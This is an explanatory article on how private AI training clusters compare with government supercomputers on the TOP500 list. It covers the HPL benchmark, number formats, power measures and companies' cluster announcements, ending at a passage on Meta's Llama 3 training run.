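# How private AI training clusters outgrew the supercomputers on the TOP500 list

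## What the TOP500 measures and what an AI training cluster is

The TOP500, published every June and November, lists the world's fastest 500 supercomputers among those whose owners take part. Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim in Germany, Erich Strohmaier and Jack Dongarra published the first edition in June 1993, when older ways of counting supercomputers no longer gave useful statistics. Dongarra, of the University of Tennessee, supplied the benchmark. Since then the top places have gone mostly to government machines, which run scientific work such as climate modelling and nuclear weapons simulation. In the mid-2020s companies built AI training clusters that exceed those machines on several measures, and most of these clusters have never appeared on the list. Government laboratories and AI companies buy machines for different kinds of arithmetic and describe them in different units,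 so any comparison has to start with the units.

### How a machine gets on the list

TOP500 compiles its list from submissions. In its call for participation, it asks submitters to open an account and enter the machine's maker, site, year of installation, field of use, processors and memory. They also report a benchmark result, in early June for one edition and in late October for the other. The organisers cross-check the submissions and, for a random sample, require the supplier to put them in direct contact with the site. They reject systems that cannot handle a range of scientific problems or that were assembled mainly to win a place on the list.

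Submission is voluntary, and TOP500 describes the list as covering the most powerful systems "known to us". Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of about 500 systems, that voluntary participation leaves large gaps, especially among cloud companies. The top-ranked machine is therefore first only among those that took part, and a machine's absence from the list doesn't indicate its size.

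### How the benchmark works

The benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), measures how long a machine takes to solve n linear equations in n unknowns. The equations are dense, meaning practically every unknown appears in every equation, so the problem has n² coefficients, which HPL fills with random numbers. Whoever runs the test chooses n, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends the largest problem that fits, using roughly 80% of the machine's memory. As n rises, the amount of arithmetic grows faster than the amount of data, so a large problem keeps the processors busy more of the time.

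The method is the elimination that schools teach for two or three equations. The program subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others, so that the first unknown drops out of them. That takes about n² multiplications and n² subtractions. Then it removes the second unknown from the equations that remain, and so on down. The total is 2n² + 2(n − 1)² + 2(n − 2)² and so forth, which adds up to about (2/3)n³ operations. Before each step the program moves the equation with the largest leading coefficient to the top, to keep rounding errors from growing. (The technical name for all this is LU factorisation with partial pivoting.)

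At the end the equations form a triangle. The last one has a single unknown, so the program solves it first and works back up through the others, which takes only about n² more operations. It then checks that the error in the answer is within a fixed bound. The operation count divided by the time taken is the machine's rate in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s.

The TOP500 rules fix the method as well as the problem. Every machine is credited with the same (2/3)n³ operations, so a program that reached the answer with fewer would show an inflated rate. The rules therefore exclude Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices using fewer multiplications. They also exclude programs that solve the equations in a format shorter than 64 bits and then refine the answer, and software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic with integers. AI chips are fastest in short formats, and these last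 two techniques might have let them use that speed. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows low-precision arithmetic.

The data file for June 2026, by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), holds enough to reconstruct a run. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the head of that edition, solved a system with n = 37,647,359. The coefficients alone, at 8 bytes each, fill about 11.3 petabytes of memory. The operation count is (2/3)n³, or 3.56 × 10²². LineShine's rate was 2.198 exaflop/s, an exaflop/s being 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the time follows:

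3.56 × 10²² ÷ 2.198 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 16,180 seconds, or about four and a half hours.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had a smaller n of 24.8 million, so the same calculation gives about 93 minutes.

### Rmax and Rpeak

The TOP500 ranks machines by Rmax, the rate each achieves on HPL. The list also gives Rpeak, a theoretical rate calculated by multiplying the operations each chip can complete per clock cycle by the clock speed and the number of chips. TOP500 compares Rpeak to a "speed of light" for the machine, a rate no program will exceed.

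Machines vary a good deal in how close they come to that ceiling. In Meuer and colleagues' figures, LineShine reached 80% of its Rpeak, El Capitan 64%, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, 51%. Ranking by Rpeak instead would change the order, putting El Capitan, at 2.82 exaflop/s, ahead of LineShine, at 2.74.

Private clusters usually have no Rmax. The figure in circulation is a peak, which an analyst calculates by multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's advertised rate. It should be compared with a government machine's peak. Comparing it with Rmax inflates the private cluster's relative performance by about a quarter if the government machine is as efficient as LineShine, and by nearly a factor of two if it is only as efficient as Aurora.

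### Number formats

Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Some bits set the scale and the rest hold the significant digits. FP64, the 64-bit format that HPL requires, keeps about 16 decimal digits. FP16 keeps about three, and FP8 about one.

Small rounding errors can build up over a long physical simulation and make its results wrong, so scientists use 64-bit arithmetic. Training a neural network means adjusting billions of parameters in small, noisy steps, and it works with much less precise arithmetic. Developers trained mainly in 32-bit formats until the 2010s and moved to 16-bit formats late in that decade. Pilz and colleagues judged that developers seemed to be moving to 8-bit formats by 2025, though developers seldom disclose which format they use.

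Chips can process short numbers faster because more of them fit through the same memory and wiring. The circuit that multiplies two numbers also grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits, so a designer can fit many 16-bit multipliers into the space of one 64-bit multiplier. Nvidia's chips also contain Tensor Cores, units that only multiply matrices and add up the results, which is most of the computation in training. On the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022 and AI companies bought in very large numbers, the 8-bit format halves the storage and doubles the throughput of the 16-bit one, according to NVIDIA (2022).

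The H100's peak rates show how far apart the formats are. One teraflop/s is 10¹² operations per second.

| Format and unit | H100 peak, teraflop/s | Multiple of the FP64 Tensor Core rate |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary cores | 34 | 0.5 |
| FP64, Tensor Cores | 67 | 1 |
| FP16, Tensor Cores | 989 | 15 |
| FP8, Tensor Cores | 1,979 | 30 |

NVIDIA's specification sheet lists rates twice as high as the table's for the two short formats, 1,979 for FP16 and 3,958 for FP8. Those rates assume sparsity, a feature that skips half of the multiplications when enough of a network's parameters are zero in a set pattern. Training runs mostly don't use it, so the table shows the rates for ordinary dense arithmetic. An unlabeled 1,979 could be either the H100's FP16 rate with sparsity or its FP8 rate without it.

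The 64-bit rate per chip also varies somewhat between list entries. The listed Rpeak of Eagle, a Microsoft machine with 14,400 H100s, works out to about 59 teraflop/s per chip. The figure for Maximus-02, owned by the cloud company Core42, is about 67. Maximus-02 uses H200s, which Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes as H100s with more and faster memory. Presumably the two submitters assumed different clock speeds.

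A computer's score at 64-bit precision doesn't reliably predict its speed at 8-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues compare Eagle with Fugaku, a Japanese government machine that has no chips built for low precision. On HPL, which measures 64-bit performance, the two are fairly close, with Eagle at 0.56 exaflop/s and Fugaku at 0.44. At 8 bits, Eagle's peak is about 29 exaflop/s and Fugaku's is 4.3.

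### What counts as an AI training cluster

An AI training cluster, which Pilz and colleagues call an AI supercomputer, is a computer system on one contiguous campus that can support training large AI models. To qualify, a system must contain suitable chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. If a chip was not already in their hardware dataset, they looked for support for short number formats, dedicated matrix units, fast memory and a record of training a notable model. When it first ran, the system must also have had at least 1% of the peak computing rate of the leading system at the time, based on the highest rate each could reach in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic.

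The 1% rule raises the threshold as the technology improves, since a cluster that led the field in 2019 would be unremarkable a few years later. *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the dataset, now sets a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100s for systems after 2024.

A system can have any owner, so a government machine with enough GPUs also qualifies. Pilz and colleagues limited each cluster to a single campus as a workable compromise. They considered counting only the chips in a single building, but that would split up clusters whose fast network runs between neighbouring buildings. They could not use a fixed distance because they did not know exactly where most of the systems were. Setting no limit would have required details of networks that owners almost never publish. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models on chips spread over several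 campuses, and the definition splits these chips into separate clusters.

Neither test covers the network that joins the chips, although training depends on it. Epoch AI notes that some GPU clusters lack the networking for the most demanding AI work. Pilz and colleagues include these clusters anyway, reasoning that an owner can upgrade the network for perhaps 10–20% of the cluster's total cost. That seems fair for a count of capacity, but a cluster can then meet the definition even if its chips have never worked together on one model.

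### H100-equivalents

Clusters contain different chips, so analysts often measure their size in H100-equivalents, which is the cluster's computing rate divided by that of one H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the peak 8-bit rates of all the chips and divides by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents may contain far fewer than 100,000 chips.

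How many H100s Fugaku is equivalent to depends on the number format. At 8 bits, its peak of 4.3 exaflop/s equals that of about 2,200 H100s. At 64 bits, its Rpeak of 0.537 exaflop/s equals that of about 8,000, at 67 teraflop/s each. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because, as far as it can tell, most frontier training runs now use that format. Pilz and colleagues tracked growth at 16 bits, which more of their older systems support. A count of H100-equivalents is hard to use if the format isn't given, particularly when one of the machines is a scientific one.

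### Three power figures

Comparing machines by power avoids the problem of number formats, but people quote three different quantities as a machine's power.

The power figure on the TOP500 is a machine's average draw during the core phase of the HPL benchmark. Under TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, submitters at the lowest of three quality levels need to meter only 40 kilowatts' worth of the machine and extrapolate to the rest. The figure can include fans and other cooling devices inside the machine, but it excludes the building's cooling plant. LineShine's listed power is 42.2 megawatts, while Eagle's entry has no power figure.

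IT power is the most that the chips, servers and network equipment can draw together. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is what the site needs from the grid or its own generators. Epoch AI estimates that in a data centre running at full load, for every 100 megawatts the GPUs draw, the servers that hold them draw 153, all the IT equipment 174 and the whole facility 244. The same cluster may therefore be described as 100 megawatts or 244, depending on what is counted. Epoch AI assumes that facility power is 1.4 times IT power in most cases, but 1.2 times for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, which tend to cool their buildings more efficiently.

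IT power and facility power both describe capacity, and actual consumption is lower. Epoch AI counts 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power across 99 AI data centres, and estimates that the centres use 60–80% of capacity on average.

To compare a listed machine with a private cluster, Pilz and colleagues multiply the TOP500 power figure by 1.5, the average ratio of peak to benchmark power among machines for which they had both, and then add the facility overhead. This method raises LineShine's figure from 42 megawatts to about 70. The correction is rough for any single machine, but leaving it out would exaggerate the private clusters' lead by about two-thirds. For private clusters, Pilz and colleagues multiplied chip power by 2.03 to account for the rest of the computing equipment. Epoch AI has since lowered that factor to 1.82, which reduces any estimate based on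 a chip count by about 10%.

### What "bigger" can mean

One cluster can be bigger than another in its number of chips, its computing rate at a stated number format, its power or its cost, and these measures can rank the same machines differently. Fugaku has about 159,000 processors, eleven times the number of H100s in Eagle, but it is slower both on HPL and at 8 bits. Pilz and colleagues found that among the leading AI clusters of 2019 to 2025, the 16-bit rate rose 2.5-fold a year, power 2.0-fold, hardware cost 1.9-fold and the number of chips 1.6-fold. Because the measures grew at different rates, the crossover, the date when the largest private cluster passed the largest government machine, may fall in a different year on each.

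## What the ranking shows: its leaders and the few company machines on it

Five machines have led the TOP500 since 2018, and public institutions own all of them. The table gives each machine's score and measured power in the first edition it led, and its most recent score.

| Machine | Owner | Editions at No. 1 | First leading Rmax, exaflop/s | Power, megawatts | Latest Rmax, exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
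| Summit | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | June 2018 to November 2019 | 0.122 | 8.8 | 0.149 |
| Fugaku | RIKEN, Japan | June 2020 to November 2021 | 0.416 | 28.3 | 0.442 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | June 2022 to June 2024 | 1.102 | 21.1 | 1.353 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | November 2024 to November 2025 | 1.742 | 29.6 | 1.809 |
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | June 2026 and November 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 | 2.198 |

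The last column differs from the fourth because laboratories rerun HPL after they add hardware or tune the software. TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) still lists El Capitan at 1.742 exaflop/s for June 2025, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gives the new measurement of 1.809. The number of processor cores rose by 2.7% and the speed by 3.8%, so the laboratory probably gained a little from tuning as well. Frontier's latest result is 23% above its first, so estimates of when the crossover happened should use the score that stood at the time.

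The leading Rmax grew 18-fold in the eight years between Summit's first score and LineShine's, or about 43% a year. Power grew 4.8-fold, or about 22% a year. Pilz and colleagues put the leading AI clusters' annual growth at 2.5-fold for the 16-bit rate and 2.0-fold for power. Power, which is easier to compare than speed, grew several times faster in the AI clusters.

LineShine also leads partly by using more electricity. It is 22% faster than El Capitan on HPL and draws 42% more power.

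### The November 2026 edition

TOP500 (2026) announced its 68th edition on 16 November in Chicago. The top ten had not changed since June, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever "by a wide margin". LineShine and El Capitan lead, followed by Frontier (1.353 exaflop/s), Aurora (1.012) and JUPITER Booster (1.000), which is at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. No other machine on the list reaches an exaflop/s.

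The combined Rmax of all 500 systems was 19.57 exaflop/s, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) in the Russian trade magazine Открытые системы. That is 4.4% more than the 18.74 exaflop/s in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June. The total had risen by 25% in the six months to June, from 14.99 exaflop/s, but LineShine alone supplied more than half of that increase. The ten fastest machines account for half of the combined Rmax.

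Most of the movement was further down the list. *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), from the Russian news site ServerNews, reports that the slowest machine on the list now runs at 2.857 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s), 7.3% faster than the slowest in June. The score needed to make the top 50 rose by 12%. The fastest newcomer was HANGANG, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, which entered at No. 12 with 342.6 petaflop/s. Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux, a US Department of Energy machine, entered at No. 14.

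In their short announcement, the organisers noted that turnover among the largest systems had slowed while installed capability kept growing. According to Открытые системы, they also see supercomputing shifting towards "AI factories", an industry term for data centres that train and run AI models. By this account, owners are also moving from machines built for record speed to machines that can serve many jobs and users at once.

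*Оновлення рейтингу TOP500 зафіксувало незмінну першу десятку суперкомп'ютерів* (2026), in the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, attributes the shortage of new TOP500 entries to hardware going to commercial AI data centres instead. It cites Epoch AI's estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has passed 15 million H100-equivalents and that five American hyperscalers owned about 71% of it at the end of 2025. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) makes the same connection. ServerNews offers a different explanation, that the market for scientific supercomputers has matured.

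Laboratories might be losing chips to richer buyers, or they might be between purchases, since a national laboratory replaces its main machine only about every five years. The count of new systems doesn't show which explanation is right. The slowdown began before November, though. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* had already judged an earlier edition the weakest for new machines since the publication began tracking them in June 2024.

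### AI machines that companies entered

Microsoft's Eagle is the only company-owned AI machine in the top ten. It entered at No. 3 in November 2023 with 561.2 petaflop/s, behind Frontier and Aurora. Microsoft has not improved on that score, and El Capitan, JUPITER Booster, LineShine and a machine owned by the Italian energy company Eni have since overtaken Eagle, which was No. 7 in June 2026.

Eagle reached 66% of its Rpeak, slightly more than El Capitan's 64%. HPL requires every processor to exchange data with others throughout the run, so Eagle's result is good evidence that a commercial cloud cluster of 14,400 GPUs can work on one calculation about as efficiently as a laboratory's machine.

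Nvidia has entered its own machines. Selene was No. 5 in November 2020 with 63.5 petaflop/s, and Eos entered at No. 9 in November 2023 with 121.4 petaflop/s. SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment company, owns CHIE-4, which was No. 21 in June 2026 with 135.4 petaflop/s.

The list doesn't state how many GPUs a machine has, but the core count usually reveals it. TOP500 counts the processor cores in a server together with the GPUs' internal processing blocks, of which an H100 has 132. Each of Eagle's servers has two 48-core processors and eight H100s:

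2 × 48 + 8 × 132 = 1,152 cores per server.

Eagle's entry lists 2,073,600 cores, which corresponds to exactly 1,800 servers and 14,400 GPUs. The same calculation works for the other two machines, assuming 56-core processors in both and counting 148 blocks for each of CHIE-4's newer B200 GPUs.

| Machine | Owner | GPUs in the listed run | Rmax, petaflop/s | Rmax per GPU, teraflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
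| Eagle | Microsoft | 14,400 H100s | 561.2 | 39 |
| Eos | Nvidia | 3,328 H100s | 121.4 | 36 |
| CHIE-4 | SoftBank | 4,088 B200s | 135.4 | 33 |

CHIE-4 has the newest GPUs but the lowest 64-bit rate per GPU. Nvidia gave the B200 less 64-bit capacity than the H100 and much more in low-precision formats. A company that replaced its H100s with the same number of B200s could therefore drop in the TOP500 ranking while its cluster became far better at training.

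Other company entries are smaller. Samsung's SSC-24, which the company uses for chip design, simulation and AI training, ranked 21st in late 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang's Gift Could Change the Game*. It was the highest-ranked machine of any Korean company. The internet companies Naver and Kakao and the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT also had entries. Core42's Maximus-02 is on the list too. In November 2025 the manufacturer HPE (2025) announced that two "sovereign AI factories" it had built were joining the list, one as the most powerful system in Canada and the other as the most powerful in Central Asia. A year later, the 27 newcomers included a system from China Telecom's cloud division that uses Chinese processors and accelerators.

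Many of these owners are telecoms companies, hardware makers or regional cloud providers. They sell computing or equipment, so a place on the list is useful publicity. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, which have built some of the largest AI clusters, have no machine in the top ten.

### Company machines for simulation

Eni owns two of the eight fastest machines on the list, HPC7 at No. 6 with 571.5 petaflop/s and HPC6 at No. 8 with 477.9. The company uses its supercomputers largely to process seismic surveys and model underground reservoirs, the kind of work TOP500 machines have always done. Counting HPC6 and HPC7 as AI clusters would raise the number of private AI machines in the top ten from one to three.

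However, hardware alone doesn't distinguish an AI cluster from other supercomputers. HPC7 uses the same AMD chips as El Capitan, which are fast in both 64-bit and shorter number formats. Its core count implies 13,736 of them, nearly as many as Eagle has GPUs, and its HPL score is 2% higher than Eagle's. Eni could train a large model on HPC7, so the reason to classify it separately is the purpose Eni bought it for. For a machine with several uses, like Samsung's, the classification is somewhat arbitrary.

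### Results in lower precision

HPL-MxP comes closer to AI training than HPL does, because most of its arithmetic can use short formats. Like HPL it poses a system of n equations, written Ax = b, where A holds the coefficients, x the unknowns and b the right-hand sides. In its simplest form the solution proceeds as follows:

1. The program does the same elimination as HPL, but in a short format such as FP16, which gives a rough answer.
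2. It computes the remaining error, r = b − Ax, in 64-bit arithmetic.
3. It reuses the finished elimination to find a correction d for which Ad is approximately r, and adds d to x.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the answer is as accurate as one computed in 64 bits throughout.

The elimination takes (2/3)n³ operations, and each round of correction takes about 4n², or 6/n as many. When n is ten million, that fraction is less than a millionth, so nearly all the counted work is in the short format.

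These are the ten fastest results in TOP500's *Highlights* for June 2026, in exaflop/s.

| Machine | Owner or site | TOP500 rank | HPL | HPL-MxP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | 2 | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | 4 | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 3 | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 1 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
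| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 5 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| HPC7 | Eni, Italy | 6 | 0.571 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| CHIE-4 | SoftBank, Japan | 21 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST, Japan | 19 | 0.145 | 2.37 | 16.4 |
| LUMI | CSC, Finland | 11 | 0.380 | 2.35 | 6.2 |
| Fugaku | RIKEN, Japan | 9 | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

(El Capitan's ratio uses its older HPL score. With the newer one it is 9.2.)

The order changes a good deal. LineShine falls from first to fourth, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the machine's modest gain to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. JUPITER Booster nearly ties with LineShine but draws well under half as much power on HPL. CHIE-4, with about 4,000 GPUs, rises from 21st to seventh and beats Fugaku, which is more than three times as fast on HPL. In November, El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier still held the first three places.

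CHIE-4 is the only company AI cluster among the ten. Eagle is almost certainly absent because Microsoft didn't submit a result. Its score can be estimated from that of ABCI 3.0, a Japanese public machine with H200s, which are H100s with better memory. Judging by its core count, ABCI 3.0 used 3,328 of them in its listed run. The organisers publish two HPL-MxP scores for it, 2.37 and 1.22 exaflop/s, presumably for two number formats. At the same rates per GPU, Eagle's 14,400 H100s would score between 5.3 and 10.2 exaflop/s, placing it somewhere between fourth and sixth. Because HPL-MxP ranks only machines with submitted results, El Capitan's first place is a lead over those machines only.

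MLPerf Training measures AI work directly. MLCommons, an industry consortium, specifies a model, a dataset and a level of quality, and submitters report how many minutes their hardware takes to reach that level. In the November 2023 round, Nvidia trained a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in 3.9 minutes on 10,752 of Eos's H100s. Microsoft used the same number of H100s in its Azure cloud and took about four minutes. The times are short because the test covers only a small part of a full training run.

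MLPerf doesn't rank clusters by size, and submitters choose how many chips to enter. Nvidia used 11,616 H100s in June 2024 and 5,120 of its newer Blackwell GPUs in November 2025. The test is so brief that, past a certain point, more chips barely shorten it, so submitters have little reason to enter a whole cluster of 100,000. MLPerf results are still good evidence that Nvidia and Microsoft could each run more than 10,000 GPUs on one training job in 2023.

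### How far a listed score can be trusted

LineShine's debut shows how a TOP500 entry adds to what is publicly known about a machine. Before June 2026, LineShine was known from a stated target of 2 exaflop/s. Jon Peddie Research recalls in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) that it treated this figure as unverified because China had submitted no HPL result since 2019. The benchmark run provided a measured speed, a problem size and a power figure. Few private AI clusters have a public measurement of this kind.

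LineShine had never been on the list before it took first place. El Capitan was No. 1 in November 2025, and nobody could tell from the ranking whether a faster machine was already running in Shenzhen. First place is also weak evidence of strength in AI. Experts cited in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) said the result might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its standing in the AI race.

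A listed score can also cover only part of a machine. Eos appeared in both the TOP500 and MLPerf in November 2023. Its TOP500 core count implied 3,328 GPUs, less than a third of the 10,752 in its MLPerf entry. A score is therefore a minimum for the computing power its owner had at the time, and the highest for a private cluster is still Eagle's, from 2023. The TOP500 doesn't show how much Microsoft or anyone else has built since, so it can't establish who owns the largest machine.

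## What companies report about their clusters, and whether each runs as one machine

The main public source for most of the largest AI clusters is the owner's announcements. An announcement usually gives a number of chips, which can mean chips the company intends to install, chips it has installed, or chips that work together on one job. Some also give a speed, often without the number format it applies to.

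| Announced | Cluster | Owner's figure | What the figure counted | Number format of any speed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Microsoft's machine for OpenAI | 10,000 GPUs | Installed | No rate given |
| January 2022 | Meta's Research SuperCluster | 16,000 A100s | Planned, with 6,080 installed | 16-bit peak |
| March 2024 | Meta's two H100 clusters | 24,576 H100s each | Installed and in use | No rate given |
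| September 2024 | xAI's Colossus | 100,000 H100s | Installed | No rate given |
| February 2025 | Colossus, enlarged | 200,000 GPUs | Installed | No rate given |
| April 2025 | Google's Ironwood pod | 9,216 TPUs | Largest size of the product | 8-bit peak |
| September 2025 | Microsoft's Fairwater, Wisconsin | "Hundreds of thousands" of GPUs | Planned | Not stated |
| Late 2025 | Amazon's Project Rainier | Nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips | Installed | No rate given |

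### Microsoft and Meta, 2020 to 2024

Microsoft described its machine for OpenAI as "a single system" with more than 285,000 CPU cores and 10,000 GPUs, and placed it among the top five on the TOP500, but gave no benchmark result. Lockwood, whose notes identify the GPUs as Nvidia V100s, marks the rank "not confirmed". The rank is plausible because Summit, with about 27,600 V100s, scored 149 petaflop/s on HPL, and 10,000 V100s would have scored about 54 petaflop/s at the same efficiency. The fifth machine on the November 2019 list, the newest at the time, scored 23.5 petaflop/s.

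In *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022), Meta forecast that its finished machine would be the fastest AI supercomputer in the world by mid-2022, with "nearly 5 exaflops of mixed precision compute". Meta (2023) announced in May 2023 that the machine was complete. The 5 exaflops was evidently a 16-bit peak, since 16,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, make 4.99 exaflop/s at their 16-bit peak of 312 teraflop/s each. HPCwire's *Facebook Parent Meta's New AI Supercomputer Will Be 'World's Fastest'* (2022) estimated an HPL score of about 227 petaflop/s by scaling up the score of Nvidia's similar Selene. Frontier scored nearly five times as much in June 2022, so comparing Meta's 5 exaflops with Frontier's 1.1 would rank the two machines in the wrong order for 64-bit work.

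Meta's March 2024 announcement gives figures for individual clusters and for the whole company. Meta (2024) had two clusters of 24,576 H100s each in operation and was training its Llama 3 models on one of them. It aimed to own 350,000 H100s in total by the end of the year. Microsoft also gave a company-wide figure in 2024, when it said it had added five supercomputers' worth of AI equipment every month since the previous November. Lockwood assumes each of these supercomputers is equivalent to Eagle, which makes 30 Eagles in six months, or about 432,000 H100s spread over Microsoft's data centres.

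Meta's two clusters also show why it matters whether clusters are counted as one machine or two. Lockwood, in *Meta's H100 clusters*, estimates that each would score about 958 petaflop/s on HPL, the same rate per GPU as Eagle. Either cluster would have ranked second on the November 2023 list, behind Frontier, and the two combined would have easily beaten Frontier. But Meta presented them as separate systems, and it had given one an Ethernet network and the other InfiniBand, a competing technology, to compare them.

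### Colossus

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. On 22 July 2024 Musk posted that training had started there "with 100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric", according to Converge Digest. (RDMA lets one server read another's memory without involving the other's processor.) In early September Musk announced that the cluster had come online over the Labor Day weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," Musk wrote, as Fortune (2024) reported.

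These two dates are six weeks apart, and the July post probably described the design more than the number of GPUs already running. Nvidia's account, as Lockwood records it, also suggests this, because it puts the start of training 19 days after the first rack arrived. To have all 100,000 GPUs running by then, at eight per server, xAI would have had to install about 660 servers a day.

Construction was still remarkably fast, since government laboratories spend years on a machine of this class. Wayne Joubert, a supercomputing specialist, offers two explanations in *Colossus versus El Capitan*, on John D. Cook's blog. xAI could buy hardware and software that suppliers had developed over many years, partly under contracts with those laboratories. It also needed the machine mainly for one kind of work, while El Capitan has to run many scientific programs.

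xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* dates the expansion to 200,000 GPUs to February 2025, 276 days after the company broke ground. It says that the doubling took 92 days. The first phase took 122 days, for a total of 214, which leaves about two months unaccounted for. xAI gives the size of the "single interconnected cluster" as both 200,000 and 180,000 H100s, and doesn't explain the difference.

Colossus also contains several types of chip. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis counted about 200,000 H100s and H200s, plus about 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. They considered Colossus the largest fully operational cluster that works as a single unit, excluding Google because it trains across several data centres.

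### The sites of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft made the boldest comparison with the TOP500. *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* says Fairwater "will deliver 10X the performance of the world's fastest supercomputer today", which was El Capitan. The claim can't be checked because Microsoft didn't specify a number format. At the rate per GPU that SoftBank's CHIE-4 achieved, ten times El Capitan's HPL score would take about 526,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. If Microsoft meant peak 8-bit performance, fewer than 4,000 would be enough.

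The number of GPUs at Fairwater is just as imprecise. In the same announcement, Microsoft wrote that hundreds of thousands of chips could train one model and that its network lets "tens of thousands of GPUs" function as one supercomputer. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) gives 2026 as the Wisconsin site's completion year, so the 2025 figure was a plan. A second Fairwater site, in Atlanta, began operating in October 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the site's equipment "can scale to" hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which is a limit of the design.

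Amazon built Project Rainier to train Anthropic's models. Lockwood quotes Amazon's count of "nearly half a million Trainium2 chips" for the project. Trainium2, Amazon's own chip, performs 8-bit arithmetic at about two-thirds the rate of an H100, so half a million of them are equivalent to roughly 330,000 H100s.

Google announced in April 2025 that a full pod of its Ironwood TPUs would reach 42.5 exaflops, more than 24 times El Capitan's 1.7. Google was comparing the pod's 8-bit peak with El Capitan's 64-bit benchmark score. El Capitan's 8-bit peak is above 80 exaflops, about twice the pod's. Google also installs many of these pods, so the size of one doesn't indicate how large Google's sites are.

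Companies describe several other sites mainly by power. Meta planned Prometheus, in Ohio, as a one-gigawatt cluster that would open in 2026. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it was running early training jobs at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle was still delivering racks of GPUs. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called xAI's next site, Colossus 2, the world's first gigawatt data centre, and Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 946 megawatts in September 2026. A gigawatt figure in an announcement normally refers to the finished site, and a site that is still filling up can have far fewer working chips than it will when finished.

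### What HPL tests besides arithmetic

A count of installed chips doesn't establish that they can work as one machine. Joubert makes this argument in defence of HPL, which critics sometimes dismiss as a test of raw arithmetic. HPL solves a system of linear equations by elimination, and each step depends on the one before. The last half of the unknowns take only an eighth of the operations, and the last tenth take a thousandth, but the processors must still exchange data at every step. Near the end they spend most of their time waiting for messages, so a slow network lowers the score.

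HPL also tests stability, because the machine has to run without crashing, often for hours, and then produce a correct answer. New machines contain faulty parts that engineers haven't yet found. Joubert writes that a system "could have lots of FLOPs but fail these basic tests".

Meta's experience supports Joubert's point about networks. In Meta's first tests of its 24,576-GPU clusters, the bandwidth between GPUs varied from 10% to 90% of what the hardware allowed, while smaller clusters reached 90% without any adjustment. Engineers brought the large clusters to the same level by changing how the software assigned jobs to servers and how the network routed data, an improvement that GPU counts do not reflect.

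Owners don't always use a cluster as one machine, even when a single network connects it. Meta's earlier research cluster, designed in 2017, had 22,000 V100s and ran 35,000 training jobs a day, so most of those jobs must have used only a small part of it.

### Single jobs on more than 10,000 chips

Reports of large training jobs are the best evidence that big clusters can work as one machine. In such a job the chips hold many copies of the model. At each step, every copy processes different text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The copies then add up these changes, called gradients, and apply the total, so they all start the next step with identical parameters. A slow copy delays all the others, and if one GPU fails, the whole job can stop.

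*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such job in detail. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 of the 24,576 H100s in one cluster. In the main phase, it ran 128 copies of the model, each on 128 GPUs. The GPUs averaged 400 teraflop/s each in 16-bit arithmetic, about 41% of their peak, for a total of 6.6 exaflop/s.

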